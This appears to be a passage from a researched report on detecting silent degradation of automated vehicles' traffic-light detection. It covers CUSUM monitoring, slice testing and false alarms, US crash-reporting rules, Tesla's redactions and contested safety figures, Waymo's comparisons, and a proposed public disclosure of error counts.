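A daily alarm set at three standard deviations would sound at 20 misses, and no day in the table reaches that level. A jump to 50 misses would set off CUSUM on the first day. But CUSUM would have no excess to add up if it were applied to the fleet's total in the original example.

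Kundu, Doo and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Monitoring Bias for Subgroups in Breast Cancer Detection AI*, used CUSUM with the same four-deviation threshold to monitor models that read mammograms. A higher threshold or a larger allowance reduces false alarms but delays real ones. Kundu and colleagues simulated drift by changing the share of patients from one subgroup, without changing the model. A CUSUM alarm can therefore mean that the mix of cases has changed, so an engineer has to check the rate within each slice before blaming the detector.

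To detect degradation, a monitor also has to use the detector's own earlier performance as its baseline. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) uses CUSUM to monitor a measure of unequal treatment between groups, again with simulated drift. Its CUSUM adds up only the amount by which the measure exceeds a limit of 0.1 plus an allowance of 0.01, so a rise from 0.02 to 0.10 would cause no alarm. A developer can run a second test against the permitted limit, since Dolin and colleagues treat comparison with earlier performance and comparison with a limit as separate tests.

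CUSUM can give an early warning only if labels arrive soon after the drive. *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts* (2025) applies it to an image classifier's calibration, meaning whether answers given with 90 per cent confidence are right 90 per cent of the time. The method works without access to the network's internals, but it still needs labels. *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (2026) calls direct monitoring of performance impractical when labels arrive late. The alternative is to monitor the inputs or the model's outputs, but this has the same weakness as the measures of unfamiliar input described earlier.

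### Near-misses

*Simulating the Unseen* (2025) argues that learning from crashes alone is statistically inefficient and proposes adding near-misses. For traffic lights, a near-miss could be an approach where the first reliable reading comes less than 45 metres from the stop line. If this happens on one low-sun approach in a thousand, the fleet in the example will have 10 near-misses a day. The calculation for 10 expected crashes then applies to one day of driving instead of ten million miles.

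However, near-misses may not rise and fall with crashes. If a near-miss means reading a light late, a detector that reads lights earlier can have fewer near-misses even as it becomes more dangerous by producing more confident false greens. If a near-miss means hard braking, a smoother planner can reduce the count without any improvement in detection. Developers should therefore check the chosen measure against confirmed failures and keep counting those failures.

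### The false alarms that slices bring

Checking many slices produces false alarms. If an engineer tests 200 slices every week, each with a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, there will be about ten false alarms a week even when nothing has changed.

One solution is to make each test stricter. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5 per cent among the 200 slices, which leaves 0.025 per cent for each. For a slice with 10 expected misses, the alarm then sounds at 24 misses instead of 16. The chance of catching a doubling falls from 84 to 21 per cent, but a fivefold increase like the one in low sun still sets off the alarm almost every time.

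Dolin and colleagues recommend methods that limit the share of alarms that are false, rather than the chance of any false alarm. These methods usually detect more real changes, but the operator accepts some wasted investigations.

Another option is to confirm each alarm on a fresh sample. Of the ten false alarms a week, a second test at the 5 per cent level would confirm only about one every two weeks. The chance of catching a doubling falls to about 71 per cent, and confirmation takes extra time and labels. This is probably the better choice when the first alarm only prompts more labelling rather than stopping the fleet.

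Singh and colleagues similarly use one part of the data to find a suspicious subgroup and the rest to test it. They also set a minimum subgroup size and a minimum loss in advance, so that trivial changes don't cause alarms. In two simulated tests with 8,000 cases from each setting, their method detected the affected subgroup 56 and 94 per cent of the time. These tests used a minimum subgroup size of 5 per cent of cases, which would exclude the low-sun slice. A developer who already knows that low sun is dangerous should therefore test it separately, with its own threshold and enough labels, instead of relying on a general search.

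## Public records: what crash reports and safety figures leave out

The tests in the previous section need labelled signal approaches, which only a developer can collect. Journalists, researchers and city officials have to rely on crash reports and whatever safety figures the companies publish. Most of these records count crashes, so they leave out cases where a vehicle misread a light but nobody else was in the way.

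### What companies must report in the US

The main American source is the Standing General Order, under which NHTSA has collected crash reports from named companies since 2021. The order covers level 2 driver assistance and automated driving systems (levels 3 to 5). The current version, NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect on 16 June 2025. It defines a crash as a physical impact that causes, or allegedly causes, damage, injury or death. A company's vehicle can be involved without touching anything. For example, if the vehicle runs a red light and another driver swerves into a pole, it is involved in the crash as long as somebody alleges that it contributed.

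The Order covers a crash only if the system was engaged at some point between 30 seconds before the crash and the end of the crash. A failed attempt to switch the system on also counts. Whether the company then has to report the crash depends on the outcome and the level of automation. The table applies the Order's rules to a car that has just driven through a red light.

| Outcome | Level 2 car | Driverless car |
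|---|---|---|
| No contact with anyone | No report | No report |
| Another car clips it, causing $600 of damage | No report | No report |
| Another driver swerves into a pole, causing $3,000 of damage | No report | Report the following month |
| Tow trucks remove both cars, but no airbag opens and nobody goes to hospital | No report | Report within five days |
| An airbag opens, somebody dies or goes to hospital, or a vehicle hits a pedestrian or cyclist | Report within five days | Report within five days |

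As the fourth row shows, the 2025 amendment kept the tow-away trigger only for driverless vehicles, though *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data* (Lambert, 2026) still lists it for level 2. A fall in level 2 reports after June 2025 could therefore come from the new threshold alone. Following a trend across that date requires removing the older crashes that would no longer qualify.

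The reporting deadlines start when the company learns of a crash, which may be long after it happened. According to NHTSA's data page, *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, companies can usually report driverless-car crashes in great detail. Many level 2 cars belong to private owners and send little or no data to the manufacturer, which may never learn of a crash unless the owner gets in touch. A company that fits better data links to its cars may therefore report more crashes even if its cars don't crash more often.

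The reports also lack a denominator, because companies don't have to say how many vehicles they have on the road or how far those vehicles drive. If a company's reports rise from 100 to 150 a year while its mileage doubles, its crash rate has fallen by a quarter, but the public file shows only the increase. Lambert finds that Tesla accounts for roughly 85 per cent of the industry's level 2 reports and that its monthly counts keep reaching new records. But he accepts that Tesla's customers probably drive more miles with driver assistance than anyone else's, so the counts alone don't show that its cars are more dangerous.

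### What Tesla redacts

The Order lets a company claim confidentiality for three fields: the version of the automation system, whether the vehicle was in conditions the system is designed for, and the free-text narrative of the crash. A claimed field stays hidden until NHTSA's chief counsel rules on the claim. Lambert reports that Tesla redacts all three on virtually every report, including 99.9 per cent of the narratives, while GM, Ford, Honda and Toyota redact essentially none of theirs.

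These fields matter most for traffic lights. The narrative is where a company is most likely to mention that its car entered the junction on red. Without it, a red-light crash looks like any other collision at a junction. NHTSA, which receives the unredacted reports, counted six red-light crashes among Tesla's when it opened the investigation described earlier. Someone with only the public file could hardly have identified them.

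Because the public records leave out the software version, readers can't compare crashes before and after an update. The crash date doesn't help much, because NHTSA publishes only the month and year. If Tesla released an update on 15 September, a crash listed under September could have happened with either version.

Lambert recovers some of the redacted information by matching the reports to local news stories, using the city, the vehicle, the speed before the crash and the time of day. This works best for fatal crashes, which newspapers cover. It can establish that driver assistance was on, but it seldom shows what the software detected. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) describes two fatal crashes in which Teslas with driver assistance engaged had stopped in live traffic lanes, and Tesla redacted the reasons.

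Some newly unredacted narratives of Tesla robotaxi crashes show how much this field can change the meaning of a report. Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* relays that a remote operator was driving in at least two of the crashes. One operator drove up a kerb into a metal fence, and the other hit a barricade at about 9 mph. Without the narratives, an analyst would probably have blamed the driving software for both.

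### Changes that NHTSA has declined to make

In 2026 NHTSA asked for public comments on continuing to collect the reports. It received fourteen, many of which proposed changes, and decided to keep the Order in its current form. *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), which NHTSA published in May, gives the agency's reasons. It describes the Order as an early-warning mechanism for finding defects, not a programme for comparing companies. NHTSA won't require total mileage because that would change the Order's focus and add to the burden, and it can request the mileage during an investigation. It also declined to require reports of near-misses.

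One of the rejected proposals, from commenters, would have added details useful for studying traffic-light failures, such as signal timing and intersection phasing. NHTSA replied that the burden would outweigh the value for finding defects, and that companies can put relevant details in the narrative. That is reasonable for the agency, which can read every narrative, but the company with the most level 2 reports almost always redacts the narrative in the public version.

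The 2025 Order runs for three years from April 2025, and the agency plans to make it a permanent regulation. Legal 500's *NHTSA Closes Out 2026 With Major AV, Tire And Recall Initiatives* (2026), a 19 November round-up, mentions no change to the Order, so the 2025 version appears to still be in force.

### California, Europe and Britain

California has long required more from companies that test automated vehicles on its roads. Companies had ten days to report any collision that caused damage or injury. They also had to file a yearly list of disengagements, which are occasions when the system failed or a test driver had to take over for safety. The yearly reports included the miles driven in automated mode, so outsiders could calculate the number of disengagements per mile.

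That rate is a poor measure of traffic-light detection because it depends on how cautious and watchful the test drivers are. The company also writes its own description of each cause, and "perception discrepancy" could refer to a red light or a plastic bag. The reports don't cover Level 2 systems such as Tesla's FSD (Supervised). In April 2025, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles published a draft revision with different reporting duties, so this description applies to reports filed under the older rules.

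A 2024 California law, AB 1777, could create a record of red-light violations that don't cause a crash. From July 2026, it allows police to issue a notice of noncompliance to the manufacturer when a driverless car breaks a traffic law. An officer still has to witness the violation or have other evidence of it, and the notice doesn't record why the car ran the light.

European rules rely more on the authority that approves a vehicle. UN Regulation 171, which covers level 2 systems, requires manufacturers to monitor safety-critical occurrences and report them to that authority. EU Regulation 2022/1426 imposes similar duties on makers of fully automated vehicles. This monitoring can include events without a crash, which the American Order leaves out, but the public has no equivalent of NHTSA's monthly file. Popa reports that the Dutch file on Tesla is also sealed.

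In Britain, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to monitor how authorised self-driving vehicles perform and to publish annual reports. The government plans to introduce the full scheme in the second half of 2027, so these reports can't show a trend before then.

| Record | What it counts | Threshold | Denominator | What the public cannot read | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
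| US Order, level 2 | Crashes | Serious outcomes in the last row of the earlier table | None | Up to three fields, on request | Five days after notice, then monthly release |
| US Order, driverless | Crashes | The same outcomes, tow-aways and most other damage | None | Up to three fields, on request | Five days or the following month, then monthly release |
| California, collisions (older rules) | Crashes of vehicles under state permits | Any damage or injury | None | Vehicle logs | Ten days |
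| California, disengagements (older rules) | Takeovers during testing | System failure or a safety need | Automated miles | Vehicle logs | Annual |
| UN and EU monitoring | Safety-related occurrences | Set by each regulation | Held by the manufacturer or authority | Usually the whole report | Periodic, faster for serious events |

### Tesla's safety claims

Company figures do account for miles driven. Tesla, for example, compares crashes per mile with FSD engaged to crashes per mile among American drivers. According to a 16 June letter to NHTSA from the Office of Senator Markey (2026), also signed by Senator Richard Blumenthal, Tesla's finance chief reportedly called a car using FSD "10x safer" than one driven by a person. Elon Musk later displayed a chart with the claim "85% less crashes", or roughly one crash where there would otherwise be seven.

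The letter followed a Reuters investigation, published on 28 May 2026, which found serious faults in the method. Electrek's *Tesla's own AI trainers don't trust 'Full Self-Driving' or its safety stats* says the investigation found the figures were inflated by a factor of three. If that factor applied to the claim of 85 per cent fewer crashes, the reduction would shrink to 55 per cent. FSD would still look safer, though the comparison would have other problems.

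The letter lists four of the method's weaknesses:

- Tesla counted its own crashes in which an airbag opened, but compared them with federal figures for crashes in which a vehicle had to be towed. Many tow-away crashes are too mild to open an airbag, so the human rate looks higher. Federal data on airbag crashes were available.
- Tesla compared its cars with all vehicles on American roads, which are much older on average and often lack features such as automatic emergency braking.
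- It counted a crash against FSD only if the system was on at impact or in the five seconds before.
- It relied on data that cars send automatically. A severe crash can destroy the transmitter, in which case the company receives nothing.

Tesla's five-second window matters especially at red lights. Suppose FSD drives into a junction on red, and the driver brakes and stops in the path of cross traffic. Another car hits the Tesla seven seconds after the driver took over. NHTSA would count FSD as engaged under the Order's 30-second rule, but Tesla would leave the crash out of its FSD total. The longer window may also count unrelated crashes caused by the driver, because a car at 50 km/h travels more than 400 metres in 30 seconds. Reporting totals for both windows would show how many crashes are counted under one but not the other.

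Reuters also interviewed nine former data labellers, a former self-driving engineer and 11 traffic-safety researchers. Carrier Management (2026), which carries the findings, reports that seven of the labellers wouldn't trust FSD to drive them, and quotes one as saying "we have all seen it fail". The labellers described near-collisions with children and a failure to pull over for emergency vehicles. Their accounts are good evidence that such failures happen, but weak evidence of how often. Labellers may mostly see clips in which something went wrong, so even a very safe system would look bad to them.

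The senators want NHTSA to require reports of mileage, fleet size, road type and operating conditions, as well as traffic violations and other incidents without a crash. They asked the agency to state by 6 July whether it had checked Tesla's claims and why it lets Tesla redact "all details" of its crashes. "All details" overstates the redaction, since the city, month, vehicle and speed remain public. The request for violations matters most here because it would cover cases in which a car ran a red light without hitting anyone.

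### Waymo's comparisons

Waymo's published comparisons are more careful. They separate crashes by severity and type, and use human benchmarks from the areas where its cars drive. The company's researchers have also adjusted for differences between districts, as described in the previous section. In a 2025 comparison covering 56.7 million miles without a human driver, they reported 96 per cent fewer injury crashes between vehicles at junctions than human drivers would have had over the same distance.

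Of the published safety figures, this one comes closest to measuring how the cars handle traffic lights. It is reassuring, because a fleet that often drove through red lights into traffic would be very unlikely to have so few junction crashes. But the category also includes left turns across traffic, junctions with stop signs and crashes in which someone else ran the light. Part of the gain may come from Waymo's cars avoiding other people's mistakes, and that benefit could hide a small rise in the cars' own false greens.

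The figure also combines many software versions, so it can't show whether the latest one reads lights better or worse than the one before.

Outside critics question how much the comparisons prove. Waymo's staff carry them out, and Markey and Blumenthal point out that NHTSA does not require companies to have their public safety statistics independently verified. Deaths are also too rare for 56.7 million miles to support a firm conclusion. American traffic kills roughly 1.2 people per 100 million miles, which works out to about 0.7 deaths over that distance. A fleet with no deaths might be much safer than human drivers or about as safe.

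### The question that a total can answer

A city deciding whether to admit driverless taxis mainly needs to know whether more or fewer people will get hurt. Crash rates measure this directly. They cover every cause, from misread lights to bad tyres, and reflect how a vehicle's parts compensate for one another. If a detector misses more red lights than it did last year but a second camera catches all of them, the car is no more dangerous, though a regulator who looked only at the detector's score would worry about it.

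A component score also doesn't show how one risk compares with another. Suppose an update leads to one more red-light crash a year but prevents twenty collisions with cyclists. Total crashes fall substantially, so it would be wrong to withdraw the update because the traffic-light score got worse. The sensible response is to keep the update and repair the detector, which requires knowing both the crash total and the traffic-light score.

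A fleet's total crash count is little help in judging what follows when traffic-light detection degrades unnoticed. If misread lights cause only a small share of the fleet's crashes, those crashes could triple and the company could still truthfully advertise almost the same safety advantage over human drivers.

### One false green without a crash

A level 2 car driving into low sun could misclassify a red light as green, and the squinting driver might not notice. If nobody is coming, the car crosses the junction at 50 km/h without a collision, and the drive continues.

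If a level 2 car misreads a red light as green and drives through without hitting anything, the Standing General Order doesn't require a report. The driver won't complain to NHTSA about an error they didn't see. A red-light camera, if the junction has one, would lead at most to a fine for the owner. California's disengagement reports don't cover level 2 cars, and nobody took over anyway. In Europe, the event could reach the approval authority if the manufacturer's monitoring detected it, but the car logged the light as green, so the event looks like normal driving.

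The event slightly lowers the crash rate in Tesla's safety figures, because the drive adds miles but no crash.

If a driverless taxi runs a red light without crashing, the company might learn of it from a passenger, from a notice issued by a police officer in California, or by comparing the car's reading of the light with that of another car at the same junction. Carrier Management mentions a "trauma team" at Tesla that reviews near-misses, so companies do look at some events without a crash. But none of this has to appear in public figures.

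Public records may not show that a detector has got worse until long afterwards. Suppose one false green in 200 ends in a crash that the company must report, and a fleet's false greens rise from 100 to 300 a year. The expected number of reportable crashes rises from 0.5 to 1.5 a year, but even at the higher rate there is a 22 per cent chance of a year without one. When a crash happens, the public file may list it as a collision in a given city and month, with the cause redacted.

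### What a useful disclosure would contain

A public record could reveal such a decline if it counted errors per signal approach, separately for each software version and for a few important subsets of approaches. The figures below are invented and assume that, for each cell, people checked 30,000 randomly chosen approaches to a light that was not green.

| Slice | False greens, old version | False greens, new version |
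|---|---|---|
| Low sun | 2 | 9 |
| Rain | 3 | 2 |
| Red arrows | 4 | 4 |

If the two versions were equally good in low sun, the new one would make at least nine of the eleven errors by chance about 3 per cent of the time. With three slices to compare, that result justifies labelling a second sample before drawing a conclusion. Anyone can still learn far more from this comparison than from the present records, and it doesn't depend on a crash.

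The disclosure should count missed reds, late readings and errors about which light applies to the car separately, since a developer could reduce one type at the expense of another. It should also give the number of times a car entered on red, including when its software had read the light correctly. For individual violations, most of a suitable form could come from the questions NHTSA sent Tesla in the red-light investigation. Those questions also cover attempted violations, so an event still counts if the driver brakes in time. Another question covers how Tesla searched for incidents, which is essential because a company that searches less thoroughly will find fewer errors.

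The time this would take is a fair objection. At the labelling speed assumed earlier, twenty slices and four software versions a year would take one company more than 13,000 hours, while NHTSA estimates 19,208 hours a year for the whole industry under the present Order. A regulator would therefore have to choose a handful of slices, and low sun and red arrows would be good candidates. It could also ask for smaller samples where a sharp rise would be enough to prompt action.

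Companies may also object that publishing error counts would help competitors, as Tesla has argued about its documents in the poor-visibility investigation. Error counts would reveal a detector's performance but very little about its design. If every company had to publish them in the same form, none would be at a disadvantage relative to the others. An independent auditor could check the labels and the sampling without releasing the images.

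NHTSA could ask for something like this in a planned rule listed by the Office of Management and Budget. The rule would identify tests of how automated vehicles behave and metrics "to predict and to track safety outcomes". Stillman reports in *US aims to set guardrails for autonomous vehicle behavior* that the agency's head told Bloomberg he wants the new requirements finished before President Trump's term ends. But in June 2026 the agency withdrew a proposed voluntary programme for evaluating automated vehicles and making their safety more transparent, according to Mondaq's *NHTSA Proposes Updates To Federal Brake Standards For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026).

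The choice between tests and tracking matters for silent degradation because a track test shows only that a car's software could stop at every red light that day, with clean cameras and familiar lamps. Showing that it still does would require figures collected on public roads for each software version. The planned rule also covers only automated driving systems, so it would not apply to a level 2 car that mistakes the same red light for green.
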